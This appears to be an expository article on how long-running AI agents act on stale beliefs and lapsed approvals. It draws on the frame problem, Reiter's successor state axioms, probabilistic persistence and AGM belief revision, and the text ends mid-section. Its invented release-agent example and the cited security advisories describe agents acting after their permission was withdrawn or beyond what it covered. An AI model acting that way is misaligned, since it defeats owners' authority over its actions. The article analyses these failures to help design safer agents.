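# When earlier beliefs stop licensing actions for long-running AI agents

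## How a belief can support an action and later cease to

A long-running AI agent is a language model that works on one task for days or weeks, running in a loop with tools that let its outputs change files, accounts or other systems. It acts on things it learned days earlier, and by then some of them will no longer be true and some of its permissions will have ended. For decades before language models existed, logicians and AI researchers studied how long a belief remains good enough to act on. Agents that keep notes and hold permissions have made this a practical problem.

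In this field, "belief" means a representation of the world that an agent's actions depend on, whether it is in a text file or in the text the model is currently processing. The term does not imply that the agent has an inner life.

### How a long-running agent works

The model takes in text and produces more text. It can take in only a limited amount at once, called the context window, and apart from what the model absorbed in training, text outside that window has no effect on the next output. Surrounding software puts the goal and a list of tools into the context, and the model writes a structured request to use one. The software carries out the request and adds the result to the context, where it can influence the next request. Prakash (2026), in *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, finds this loop in most agents, from coding agents such as Claude Code to personal assistants such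 as OpenClaw.

Tools let an agent's mistaken beliefs cause harm. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) defines a tool invocation as any request through a model that causes an outside system to read, write, compute, transmit or act on information. This includes both reading a mailbox and deleting one. The paper cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026 for a single connection standard, the Model Context Protocol, with a growing share that take actions.

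A week of work does not fit into a context window. One remedy is compaction, which replaces a long working context with a shorter summary so the agent can continue, though the summary may leave out something important. Another is persistent memory, which consists of notes or records that an agent keeps outside the model and reads back in later sessions. MemGPT, a system from 2023, moves information between the context and an external store, much as an operating system moves data between fast and slow memory. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memory*, review a dozen or so such methods and object that they all produce a reworked record of past evidence, while the agent needs an estimate of how things stand now. A long context mixes observations of earlier states with judgments the model made, which makes it hard to tell which of them still hold.

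The software around the model may also store approvals. It can stop and ask a person before a risky action, and saving the answer avoids the tedium of asking every time. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) traces these approvals through the code of long-lived agents, from an "approval source", where a user's decision creates or changes a stored permission, to an "authorization point", where the program checks that permission to decide whether an action may go ahead without another question. By then, a yes that someone gave in conversation has become a grant, a recorded permission for an agent to do a stated thing.

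Recovering from a crash can also carry old information forward. Under durable execution, which Prakash describes, the system records the result of every step that touches the outside world. After a failure, the program runs again, skips the steps it has completed and rebuilds its state from the record. The agent therefore does not repeat an order whose result is on record, though it may place a duplicate if the crash comes after the order goes out but before the system records the result. A check that ran on Monday is also skipped if the program restarts on Friday, unless the designer has arranged for it to run again.

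### How long agents run

The most cited measurements come from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced its measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the time humans typically take for tasks that a model completes with 50% success. METR times skilled people on each task, runs the agent on the same tasks, fits a curve of the agent's success rate against the human times, and finds the time at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes for an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5, which METR added to its list in August 2025. Across models released between early 2019 and March 2025, the horizon grew exponentially, doubling at a roughly steady interval. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements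 above 16 hours were unreliable with its set of tasks. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are rising fast and getting harder to measure.

METR's time horizon trend is more robust than its individual horizon estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically off by as much as one person's time differs from another's.

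METR says its time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent runs. It notes that agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. METR's tasks are also self-contained, so little in them is likely to change unless the agent changes it. Most paid work, however, involves other people who also change things.

Elapsed time matters more for stale information, and most of it is waiting. Prakash's example is an agent that orders parts for a manufacturer. It collects quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order, and waits three weeks for the goods. The agent works in short bursts, and between them the supplier may raise the price or stop answering. Holloran (2026), in *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months*, describes a different pattern, in which an unattended computer starts a coding agent five times a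 day on eight software projects. Each session proposes changes, Holloran reviews and merges them, and the next session starts from the code as it then stands. This is one developer's account, but the arrangement is easy to copy. If a session leaves notes about the code, a person may change that code before another session reads them.

### What an action rests on

In an invented example, a release agent has to publish a new version of a company's software to the production server, the machine that customers use. On Monday it runs the tests, and they all pass. It looks up the production server's address and stores it in a memory file. The product's owner approves the release. Other work comes first, so the agent doesn't publish until Friday.

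A premise is a proposition that must hold for a particular action to be correct and permitted. The Friday release has at least three:

- the code that goes out passes the tests;
- the stored address belongs to the production server;
- the owner's approval still stands.

A belief licenses an action when the action is justified only if the belief still holds. The agent's beliefs in these three propositions license the release. The agent may also have noted that the project began in 2019, but that belief doesn't license the release, which would be just as justified if the project had begun in 2020. A belief is stale if it was true or warranted when the agent formed it and no longer is.

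Many of these problems arise when an agent uses a belief about the past to justify an action in the present. "The tests passed on Monday" and "the owner said yes on Monday" don't become false as time passes, but the release requires that the tests pass and the owner approves now. To infer this, the agent has to assume that nothing relevant has changed since Monday. No agent can avoid such assumptions altogether, because it cannot recheck everything before every step.

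Each of the three premises can fail while the other two hold. The table follows three versions of the same week.

| Day | The code changes | The server moves | The approval ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Tests pass, address stored, owner approves | Tests pass, address stored, owner approves | Tests pass, address stored, owner approves |
| Tuesday | A colleague merges a late fix | | |
| Wednesday | | Operations staff move production to a new machine and keep the old one for training | |
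| Thursday | | | The owner withdraws the approval because a large customer has asked for a delay |
| Friday | The agent publishes code that no test has covered | The agent publishes sound code to the training machine | The agent publishes sound code to the right machine without permission |

Rerunning the tests on Friday morning would reveal the merged fix, but nothing about the address or the approval. The agent's own records are the same in all three weeks and in a fourth week when nothing went wrong.

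Luo and colleagues give the standard formula for what an ideal agent would carry forward instead of a note:

$$b_t(s) = P(s_t = s \mid h_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the actual state of the world at time $t$, $h_t$ is everything the agent has done and observed so far, and $b_t(s)$ is the probability it should give to the world's being in state $s$. Because $b_t$ concerns the world at time $t$, the probability that an earlier observation still holds ought to fall as time passes, even when the agent learns nothing new. Suppose each premise of the release has a 2% chance of lapsing each day, independently of the others. After four days, one premise still holds with probability $0.98^4$, about 92%, and all three hold with probability $0.98^{12}$, about 78%. A memory file doesn't record this decline, because the stored address is the same string on Friday as on Monday and nothing stored with it indicates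 how often servers move.

### Four failures that look alike from outside

Suppose the Friday release goes to a machine other than the production server. The log of the final command shows a wrong address, but at least four different sequences of events could have produced it.

The belief may have expired, as it would if the address was right on Monday but production moved on Wednesday. It may never have been true, because the agent copied the address from an outdated page or the model made it up. Luo and colleagues warn that a model that writes its own belief updates can introduce inferences that no evidence supports. The agent may have lost the belief. For example, the correct address was in the notes, but a compaction dropped it and the model filled the gap with a plausible address from an example file. Or the agent may have failed to use a true belief, writing a different address in the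 command even though the correct one was in the context.

An investigator can separate these cases by asking three things about the belief that the action needed or used.

| What happened to the belief | True on Monday? | True on Friday? | In the context on Friday? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It expired | yes | no | yes |
| It was never true | no | no | yes |
| The agent lost it | yes | yes | no |
| The agent ignored it | yes | yes | yes |

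A real case can fit more than one row. For example, the agent might learn of the move on Wednesday and write it down, but a compaction might then remove the correction and keep the old address. In that case, the old belief has expired and the agent has lost the new one.

Distinguishing these cases matters because they need different remedies. If the address has expired, a fresh lookup on Friday fixes the problem. If the address was never right, a second lookup helps only if it uses a better source than the first. If the agent has lost the belief, a lookup helps only if something prompts the agent to do it, and a missing note won't. If the agent ignored the correct address, it already had all the information it needed, so more is unlikely to help. A check outside the model that compares the command with the current address would stop the release.

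The same distinction applies to permissions, which may have expired or may never have covered the action. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines seventeen security advisories, all since fixed, from three deployed agent products. In twelve, the approval had never covered what the agent went on to do, and nothing had changed in between. In the other five, the approval remained in force after the facts it depended on had changed, such as when a script was rewritten or a policy tightened. Seventeen advisories from three products are not enough to estimate a rate for agents in general, but they show that an agent acting without valid permission may never have had it.

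### Why permission can lapse while the facts stay the same

In the week when the owner withdraws the approval, the release agent's factual beliefs about the code and the server are all still true on Friday. Santos-Grueiro uses nearly the same case, in which an agent prepares a deployment and someone then revokes the only approval for it. The software, its destination and its specification do not change. The receiving service finds that the version numbers match, applies the change and reports success.

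The check misses the problem because an approval depends on a decision by someone with the authority to make it, and that decision doesn't change the code or the server. On Friday morning, an agent could confirm everything it believed about the software and the server and still have no permission to publish. Many organisations also record approvals and versions in separate systems, with one service recording who may do what and another tracking versions. Santos-Grueiro calls the permission a "grant" and reserves "premise" for the facts it depends on.

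An agent can hold a valid access token and still lack authority for the action it is about to take. Surapani and colleagues separate authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorization, which determines whether that request is allowed. The release agent's login to the production server may still work on Friday after the owner has withdrawn an approval, because nobody had a reason to change the password.

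What a program can learn from a stored approval depends on which details were saved with it. *When Consent Outlives Context* tests this by keeping the stored approval fixed, changing one attribute of the proposed action at a time, and observing whether the program's decision changes. If the release agent's software had saved only "publishing: allowed", with no version, destination or date, every later attempt to publish would match the record. Even a precise record fails if the owner withdraws the approval and the record isn't updated, for instance because the owner mentioned it only to a colleague.

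A permission can also depend on the facts. An approval often covers a particular state of affairs, so a change in the facts may end it without anyone withdrawing it. In one of Santos-Grueiro's examples, an owner approves a change to a support ticket at version 7, and the approval no longer covers the change once the ticket moves to version 8. (A permission can also end on a set date or when its task is complete.) Tuesday's late fix may therefore remove two of the release agent's premises at once, because no test has covered the new code and the owner approved the old code. The owner's withdrawal on Thursday removes only the permission, and checking the tests and the address would reveal no problem.

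## Assuming that unmentioned things stay the same: the frame problem

To publish on Friday, the release agent has to infer Friday's facts from Monday's. AI researchers faced the same task in the 1960s, when they tried to get computers to plan by logical proof. They could easily write down what an action changes. The difficulty, known as the frame problem, was how to represent and work out what an event leaves unchanged, preferably without listing every unchanged thing.

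### The situation calculus

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named the problem in a 1969 paper on the situation calculus, a logical language for describing a changing world. In the version now in common use, a situation is a history of actions. The initial situation is $S_0$, and $do(a, s)$ is the situation that results from performing action $a$ in situation $s$. For example, $do(approve, do(runTests, S_0))$ is the situation after someone runs the tests and the owner then approves the release. A fluent is a property that can be true in one situation and false in another. The designer writes an effect axiom for each change that an action causes, such as an axiom stating that the release is approved after $approve$.

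McCarthy and Hayes tried to prove that a person who looks up a number in the telephone book and dials it will end up in conversation. The proof failed because their axioms didn't imply that the person still had a telephone after looking up the number, so they had to add that as an assumption.

An assumption like this is called a frame axiom, and a realistic description needs a great many. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* estimates almost one for every pairing of an action with a property, since most actions leave most properties unchanged. An agent with 20 actions and 50 properties could need up to 1,000. Lespérance, Levesque and Reiter, in *A Situation Calculus Approach to Modeling and Programming Agents*, give twice that figure, with one axiom for a true property staying true and another for a false one staying false. Each new tool would add up to 50 pairings.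 The release agent would need an axiom stating that sending an email doesn't move servers in order to conclude that its stored address is still right after it sends one.

### Why a simple default of persistence fails

The obvious remedy is a general rule that a property stays the same unless there is evidence that something changed it. Researchers call this the common sense law of inertia. Under this rule, evidence of a change has to remove the conclusion that the property stayed the same. Classical logic can't express this because it is monotonic, which means that adding a premise never removes a conclusion.

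In the 1980s researchers therefore built nonmonotonic logics, which allow a conclusion to be withdrawn when new information is added. McCarthy's version, circumscription, treats each change in a fact as an abnormality and assumes no more abnormalities than the axioms require. A history that fits the axioms is minimal if no other such history has a proper subset of its abnormalities. A conclusion follows only if it is true in every minimal history.

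*Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem* (Hanks and McDermott, 1986) tests this on an example now known as the Yale shooting problem. A person is alive. Someone loads a gun, waits, and shoots the person. The axioms are that loading makes the gun loaded, that a shot from a loaded gun kills, and that everything else persists unless it is abnormal. No axiom gives waiting any effect. Readers conclude that the person dies, but two histories are minimal.

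| After this action | Intended history | Unintended history |
|---|---|---|
| Loading | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun loaded |
| Waiting | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun not loaded |
| Shooting | Dead | Alive |
| The only abnormality | The shot ends the person's life | The gun stops being loaded during the wait |

Every history contains at least one abnormality. If the gun is still loaded after the wait, the shot kills the person, and if it isn't, it became unloaded while nothing was happening. Each history in the table has exactly one abnormality, so both are minimal. Circumscription therefore supports only conclusions that hold in both, and the person is dead in only one of them. Hanks and McDermott got the same result in two other nonmonotonic logics, and also when they replaced the situation calculus with a different representation of time.

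The release has the same structure. Suppose the production server accepts only approved releases. The owner approves the new version, and the agent waits and then publishes it. In one minimal history, the approval lasts and the new version replaces the old. In another, the approval lapses during the wait for no reason, and the old version stays. Minimising exceptions gives no reason to prefer either history.

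People prefer the intended history because they reason forward in time and assume that things stay normal for as long as possible. Hanks and McDermott call such histories chronologically minimal, a term they credit to Yoav Shoham, who was then building a logic around the idea. Vladimir Lifschitz had extended circumscription to express the same preference. Hanks and McDermott were not very impressed by this, because the intended history is selected by the preference for late exceptions, which the logic only formalizes.

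They also pointed out a limit of the preference itself. If several years had passed between the wait and the shot, it would be reasonable to assume that the gun was no longer loaded. Under chronological minimality, one assumes that it stays loaded forever unless a fact contradicts this. That assumption works well enough for a puzzle with three actions, but less well for a memory file that may go unread for months.

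### Reiter's solution

The solution that became standard does without a default. Reiter (1991), in *The Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, collects everything that can change a given property and assumes that the collection is complete. The subtitle describes the result as "a simple solution (sometimes)". For a fluent $F$ and any action $a$ that is possible in situation $s$:

$$F(do(a,s)) \leftrightarrow \gamma_F^{+}(a,s) \lor \big(F(s) \land \lnot \gamma_F^{-}(a,s)\big)$$

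Here $\gamma_F^{+}(a,s)$ means that $a$ makes $F$ true, and $\gamma_F^{-}(a,s)$ means that $a$ makes $F$ false. So $F$ holds after $a$ if and only if either $a$ makes it true, or it held before and $a$ does not make it false. Reiter called this a successor state axiom. Each property needs only one, so 50 of them replace the 1,000 frame axioms.

For the release agent, a designer would start by filling in two lists for each premise.

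| Property | What makes it true | What makes it false |
|---|---|---|
| The current code has passed the tests | Running the tests on sound code | Merging new code |
| Production is on machine $m$ | Moving production to $m$ | Moving production to another machine |
| The release has approval | The owner approves | The owner withdraws the approval, or someone merges new code |

The last row gives this axiom:

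$$Approved(do(a,s)) \leftrightarrow a = approve \lor \big(Approved(s) \land a \neq withdraw \land \lnot\exists x\,(a = merge(x))\big)$$

On Monday the action is $approve$, so the release has approval. On Tuesday the agent sends a weekly report. The release already had approval, and sending a report is neither a withdrawal nor a merge, so the approval carries over. The designer doesn't need an axiom about how reports affect approvals, but does have to state that actions with different names are different actions. Otherwise, sending a report might be the same action as withdrawing approval. The same reasoning carries the other two premises forward, so on Friday the agent can prove that all three hold.

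If someone adds Tuesday's late fix to the history, the axioms make both the test result and the approval false after $merge(fix)$ but leave the address unchanged. The agent would have to run the tests and ask the owner again, but it would know that it doesn't need to look up the server.

Such axioms also let us reason backwards from a change to its possible causes. *Explanation Closure, Action Closure* treats Reiter's method as an extension of explanation closure, in which an axiom lists the events that could account for a change. If the release was approved on Monday but isn't on Friday, the axiom implies that someone withdrew the approval or merged new code. An investigator could use the axiom to decide which logs to search.

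Indirect effects take more work. Moving a cup also moves the spoon in it, and the designer has to account for the spoon's new position in the axiom for spoons. Lespérance and colleagues refer to an extension that compiles such side effects into the successor state axioms. Given this and similar work, Murray Shanahan, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, considers the technical frame problem "more-or-less solved".

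### Changes the agent didn't make

Reiter's solution depends on the lists being complete and on the agent having the right history to apply them to. De Giacomo, Lespérance and Levesque (2000), in *ConGolog, a concurrent programming language based on the situation calculus*, state the underlying assumption that all changes to the world result from named actions. *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains* (2024) still sets up the situation calculus this way. Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *KR & R*, list the absence of hidden outside actions and unnamed events among the limitations of the basic formalism.

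Other people and programs break the assumption in two ways. First, an event can be missing from the agent's history. If a colleague merges the late fix on Tuesday and the agent doesn't notice, every axiom is correct and every step of Friday's proof is valid, but the proof relies on a history that leaves out the merge. Better monitoring would help with this. Second, a cause can be missing from the designer's lists. Suppose the company adopts a rule on Wednesday that every approval lapses when a security incident begins. Even an agent that knew of the rule and the incident would still derive that the approval stands until it was given a new axiom, because its current one mentions only withdrawals and merges.

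Logicians can allow for other people's actions by adding exogenous events, which are events that happen outside the agent's own program. In ConGolog, a language for writing such programs, the designer marks certain actions as exogenous with a predicate $Exo$. A small extra program then stands in for the rest of the world:

$$\delta_{EXO} = (\pi a.\; Exo(a)?;\; a)^{*}$$

The program $\delta_{EXO}$ picks any action $a$, checks that the designer has declared $a$ exogenous, lets it happen, and repeats this zero or more times. The designer runs $\delta_{EXO}$ alongside the agent's program $\delta$, written $\delta \parallel \delta_{EXO}$, so outside events can occur between any two of the agent's steps.

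The ConGolog paper includes an elevator controller, where the exogenous events are people pressing call buttons, changes in temperature, smoke, and someone resetting the smoke alarm. The simplest controller serves the lit buttons and, when none are left, sends the elevator to the first floor and stops. If someone presses a button while the elevator is on its way down, the controller doesn't respond. De Giacomo and colleagues fix this by making the controller recheck the buttons after each floor. The release agent could recheck its premises in much the same way, though looking them up may take more work than reading a button.

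For the release agent, the designer would declare merges, server moves and withdrawals exogenous. The agent then can't prove on Friday that its premises hold, because a merge or a withdrawal could have happened during the week. This prevents the false proof, but the agent still doesn't know which of these events, if any, happened.

What should it believe in the meantime? Lespérance and colleagues represent an agent's knowledge by the set of situations it considers possible, and they discuss several policies for other agents' actions:

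- All actions are public, so the agent learns of each one as it happens. The release agent would get a notice of every merge, move and withdrawal, and could keep its beliefs up to date.
- The agent allows for any number of unseen actions at every step. It then loses whatever it knew about properties that outsiders can change, unless its own latest action sets or observes them. By Tuesday the release agent would know none of its three premises.
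- The agent assumes that nobody else has acted, and revises its beliefs when it finds a contradiction. The release agent may find none until after it has published.

They concede that allowing for everything would usually leave agents with too little knowledge. Allowing for everything works in their example, a system for arranging meetings, because only a user's own schedule manager can change that user's schedule. A company could similarly protect a test result by blocking merges between the test run and the release, but the owner could still withdraw the approval. Kelly and Pearce (2015) later gave an account of knowledge for settings where several agents each observe only part of what happens.

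All these policies require someone to decide who can affect what. *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem* says this may be an ultimate limit of the logical approach, since there may be no uniform way to make that decision, and suggests that probabilistic methods look promising.

### How quickly facts go out of date

The policies above treat an unseen change as either certain not to have happened or always possible. Thomas Dean and Keiji Kanazawa instead used a probability that a fact still holds, which falls over time. In *Probabilistic Temporal Reasoning*, Dean and Kanazawa (1988) observed that an agent that has to wait for definite news of a change may be stuck believing a proposition indefinitely because it can't infer what ended it. Their *Persistence and Probabilistic Projection* (1989) gives the example of a commuter who leaves a newspaper on a train. The commuter can easily predict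 that the newspaper won't be there on the next ride, but probably can't predict who will take it or when.

They give each kind of fact a survivor function, which is the probability that the fact still holds after a given time if nothing further is known. The simplest survivor function has a constant hazard $\lambda$, meaning that a fact which has lasted so far always has the same chance of lapsing in the next hour or day:

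$$P(\text{still true after time } t) = e^{-\lambda t}$$

The mean life of the fact is $1/\lambda$. If server addresses last 30 days on average, then $\lambda = 1/30$ per day, and an address is still correct with probability $e^{-1/30} \approx 0.97$ after one day, $e^{-7/30} \approx 0.79$ after seven, and $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$ after thirty. So an address that was correct one mean life ago is now more likely wrong than right. The 2% daily risk assumed earlier for each of the release agent's premises is also a constant hazard, and it gives each premise a mean life of about 50 days.

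Notes in a memory file often lack a date. In that case Dean and Kanazawa average the survivor function over the times at which the fact might have become true:

$$P(\text{true at } t) = \int_{-\infty}^{t} f(z)\, e^{-\lambda (t-z)}\, dz$$

where $f(z)$ is the probability density of its having become true at time $z$. If an address with a mean life of 30 days became correct at some unknown point in the last 30 days, and all those days are equally likely, the probability that it still holds is $1 - e^{-1}$, or about 0.63. A date on the note would have let the agent separate a good bet from a poor one.

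Dean and Kanazawa's system, which they wrote for a robot foreman loading trucks at a factory, estimates lifetimes from past observations. It records how long trucks wait before their drivers give up and leave, then fits a curve to those records. This means someone has to check repeatedly whether a fact still holds. Their fit also contains an arithmetic error. For constant-hazard curves, they use the average lifetime as the half-life, but under a constant hazard half of the facts have lapsed by 69% of the average lifetime. With a 30-day average, their rule gives a probability of 0.50 that a fact still holds after 30 days, instead of 0.37.

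Dean and Kanazawa acknowledge that a constant hazard is wrong for many kinds of fact. It implies that age doesn't matter, so an approval that has stood for a year is as safe to rely on for the coming week as one given this morning. It also makes the probability that a fact still holds fall fastest at the start. But few truck drivers leave in the first minutes, most leave around some typical time, and a few stay longer. Dean and Kanazawa found that with a constant hazard, the robot may choose to load the truck that arrived later because it calculates that this truck is more likely to still be there, while the driver who has waited longest is about to leave. Their remedy is an initial delay during which the probability doesn't fall. They also consider a straight-line decline after the delay.

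The table compares three curves that a designer might draw for addresses that last 30 days on average.

| Curve | After 1 day | After 7 days | After 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard, mean life 30 days | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.37 |
| Constant hazard, with the average used as the half-life | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| No decline for 10 days, then a straight fall to zero on day 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

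Depending on the curve chosen, the chance that the address is wrong after a week is either one in five or zero, and the average alone isn't enough to determine which.

A constant hazard rate is even less accurate when changes follow known dates or events. If operations staff move production on the first of every month, an address recorded on the 2nd is safe for weeks, while one recorded on the 30th is nearly useless. Dean and Kanazawa's example is an announcement that the factory will close in 15 minutes, which sends a batch of drivers home at once. They treat a sudden drop in the recorded curve as a sign that the system is missing a cause, and they can add known events to the formula. If the decay rate already includes the effect of those events, the formula counts them twice. *A Model for Reasoning About Persistence and Causation* (Dean and Kanazawa, 1989) represents both cause and effect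 and the tendency of facts to persist in one network of probabilities.

Using a single rate for a class also ignores differences within it. Some servers move monthly and some never do, so an address that has lasted a year probably belongs to a stable server and is less likely to change than the average address in its class. Multiplying the probabilities of the three premises, as the previous section did, assumes that they fail independently, but one merge invalidates both the test result and the approval.

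How low the probability should fall before the agent looks again depends on the cost of looking and the cost of being wrong.

### The dispute over relevance

Philosophers adopted the name "frame problem" for a broader worry. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Daniel Dennett first raised it in the philosophical literature in 1978, by asking how a creature with many beliefs can update them when it acts, keeping them roughly faithful to the world. Jerry Fodor asked in 1983 how a robot's program determines which beliefs to re-evaluate after an action.

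The encyclopedia's example is a robot that takes a cup from a cupboard to make tea. It has to update its record of where the cup is, but it can leave its records of the room temperature and the teapot alone. If a spoon was resting in the cup, though, the spoon has moved too. The robot could check every entry after each movement if its database were small, but not if it had anything like human knowledge.

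Most symbolic AI programs use what Drew McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy, in which the program changes only the entries it has identified as affected. This takes little computation, but the robot might miss the spoon's entry, and the strategy doesn't settle how it could determine that it has found every affected entry. Fodor called this Hamlet's problem, "when to stop thinking".

One answer is that the robot need consider only what is relevant, but relevance depends on the task. A robot making tea has to register that the cup is now where the teapot can fill it, whereas the free space left on the shelf matters if the task is cleaning the cupboard. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus saw a regress here, because the program has to recognise the context to determine which features are relevant, and has to pick out relevant features to recognise the context. Fodor added that in principle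 anything might be relevant to anything, much as any observation might bear on a scientific theory.

McDermott replied that people also miss consequences of their actions, as any novice chess player does, so a machine that stops thinking too early is in principle no worse off. That seems right as a defence of imperfect machines. Fodor answered that an engineer still has to set a cut-off somewhere, and can't work out where from the fact that people make mistakes.

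Fast search doesn't remove the difficulty either. Suppose that on Wednesday the release agent reads a message that the training team has just been given a server. The message doesn't mention production or the release, but it bears on the stored address because the server is the old production machine. The agent could search its notes for that machine's address and find the entry instantly, but it first has to recognize that the message is a reason to search. The same problem arises in the encyclopedia's example of a web search for "banana" and "mandolin". An index finds every page that contains both words, and the puzzle is how a reasoner could work out that those were the words to look for.

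Fodor also attacked the assumption that most things stay the same. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on, so flicking the switch changes a property of every particle in the universe. Whether most things persist therefore depends on which properties one counts, and nobody has a principle that rules fridgeons out. Agents' notes raise a milder version of this problem. After reading the same page, an agent might write "version 4.2 is the newest", which becomes false with the next release, or "version 4.2 came out in March", which stays true.

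Scholars disagree about how much of this bears on the original problem. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, considers the philosophers' objections only superficially related to it. Shanahan distinguishes the logical problem, which he thinks is no longer a serious obstacle, from the philosophical one, which he thinks designers can ignore if they only want useful programs. Critics answer that AI's successes came in narrow domains, where someone could fix the set of relevant facts in advance. The release agent, with its three premises, works in such a domain, but a personal assistant that reads its owner's mail for months does not.

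Language models are neural networks, so nobody writes frame axioms for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that researchers who don't use symbolic representations don't face the logical problem in their daily work. It also cites philosophers who argued in 1998 and 2010 that the wider problem arises in neural networks too. Those arguments predate today's models and don't settle how well a model picks out what is relevant. But the tea-making robot's difficulty arises because it stores explicit, sentence-like descriptions of the world, and an agent's memory file stores them too. When the agent adds a line about the training team's server, the line with the old address stays until something prompts the agent to change it.

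## Revising, updating and retracting beliefs

When the release agent finds out that the training team's server is the old production machine, it has to correct the stored address and work out what else in its notes relied on that address. The standard theory of such changes, known as AGM, comes from a 1985 paper by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), it grew partly out of Alchourrón and Makinson's earlier work on changes to legal codes. Repealing a law poses much the same problem as withdrawing an agent's permission, because other rules may depend on the one removed.

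### Adding, removing and replacing beliefs

AGM represents an agent's beliefs as a set $K$ of sentences that already contains everything that follows from it. If $Cn(A)$ is the set of all logical consequences of $A$, this means that $K = Cn(K)$. The theory has three operations:

- Expansion, $K + p$, adds $p$ and removes nothing, so $K + p = Cn(K \cup \{p\})$.
- Contraction, $K \div p$, removes $p$, along with enough other beliefs that $p$ no longer follows from the rest.
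- Revision, $K * p$, adds $p$ and removes whatever would make the result inconsistent.

The release agent expands its beliefs when it learns the name of a new customer. It contracts them when it discovers that the page where it found the server's address is unreliable but doesn't learn the right address. It revises them when the operations staff tell it that production is on another machine.

Only expansion has a single natural definition. *Belief Revision* (Gärdenfors, 1992) gives the example of a database with four statements: all European swans are white, the bird in the trap is a swan, it comes from Sweden, and Sweden is in Europe. If the bird turns out to be black, at least one of these statements has to be given up, and logic alone doesn't determine which.

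AGM therefore sets postulates that any rational revision should meet, but does not specify which qualifying revision to use. Six of these postulates are basic.

| Postulate | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | The result contains all its own consequences | $K*p = Cn(K*p)$ |
| Success | The agent believes the new information | $p \in K*p$ |
| Inclusion | The agent adds nothing beyond $p$ and what follows from $p$ and its old beliefs | $K*p \subseteq K+p$ |
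| Vacuity | If $p$ doesn't contradict the old beliefs, the agent keeps them all | If $\lnot p \notin K$, then $K*p = K+p$ |
| Consistency | The result is consistent if $p$ is | If $p$ is consistent, so is $K*p$ |
| Extensionality | The wording of $p$ makes no difference | If $p \leftrightarrow q$ is a logical truth, then $K*p = K*q$ |

Contraction has similar postulates. The most disputed one is Recovery:

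$$K \subseteq (K \div p) + p$$

Under Recovery, an agent that gives up a belief and later regains it also regains every other belief it lost in the process. The encyclopedia's counterexample is a reader who learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, finds out that the book is a novel, and then hears from a reliable source that Cleopatra had a child. Recovery would restore the reader's belief that she had both a son and a daughter.

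Recovery could restore an agent's permissions. Suppose a file lists approvals for versions 4.2 and 4.3 but turns out to be a training exercise, so the agent stops believing that either version has approval. A colleague then mentions that one of them does. Under Recovery, the agent believes again that both do, because its original belief set contained "if either version has approval, both do", and Recovery requires the agent to keep that belief.

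Revision and contraction are connected by the Levi identity, which takes its name from the philosopher Isaac Levi:

$$K * p = (K \div \lnot p) + p$$

To revise by $p$, the agent first gives up the belief that $p$ is false and then adds $p$. Gärdenfors shows that revision defined this way meets all six basic postulates even if the contraction violates Recovery, so one can reject Recovery and keep the theory of revision.

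### Deciding what to give up

Suppose the release agent believes that production is on machine A and that production runs on only one machine. These beliefs imply that production isn't on machine B. The operations staff then tell the agent that production is on B. To accept this, the agent has to give up either its belief that production is on A or its belief that there is only one production machine. If it gives up the second belief, it may publish to both machines.

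AGM makes this choice with entrenchment, a ranking of beliefs by how reluctant the agent should be to give them up. Writing $p < q$ means that $q$ is more entrenched than $p$. No belief can outrank anything that it implies, and "$p$ and $q$" has the same rank as the weaker of its two parts. Gärdenfors's definition of contraction and the Levi identity together give a test for what the agent believes after learning any consistent $p$:

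$$q \in K * p \iff \lnot p < (p \to q)$$

The agent ends up believing $q$ if it believed "if $p$, then $q$" more firmly than it believed that $p$ is false.

Here $p$ is "production is on B". Suppose the rule that there is only one production machine has rank 3, and the belief that production isn't on B has rank 1. "If production is on B, it isn't on A" follows from the rule, so it has at least rank 3. The opposite conditional, "if production is on B, it is also on A", can only have rank 1, because the two conditionals together are equivalent to "production isn't on B". Since the first conditional's rank is more than 1, the agent concludes that production isn't on A and drops the old address.

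The approval survives if "if production is on B, the release still has approval" ranks above 1. So someone has to supply a ranking that covers both the lines in the agent's notes and how each line bears on the others. Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, observe that the theory gives little guidance on how to get these rankings from users, data or experts. The criteria people use can also conflict. Doyle (1992), in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, notes that one belief might be more entrenched than another because it is more recent, has stood for longer, or comes from a higher authority. Preferring the newest note would protect an agent from many stale beliefs, but it would also let a forged message from this morning override the owner's decision from last week.

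### New evidence and a changed world

Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon argued in 1991 that the AGM postulates fit only some changes of belief. In *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992), they use "revision" only for incorporating new information about a world that has stayed the same, and "update" for bringing beliefs up to date after the world has changed. They show that the AGM postulates need drastic modification to describe updates.

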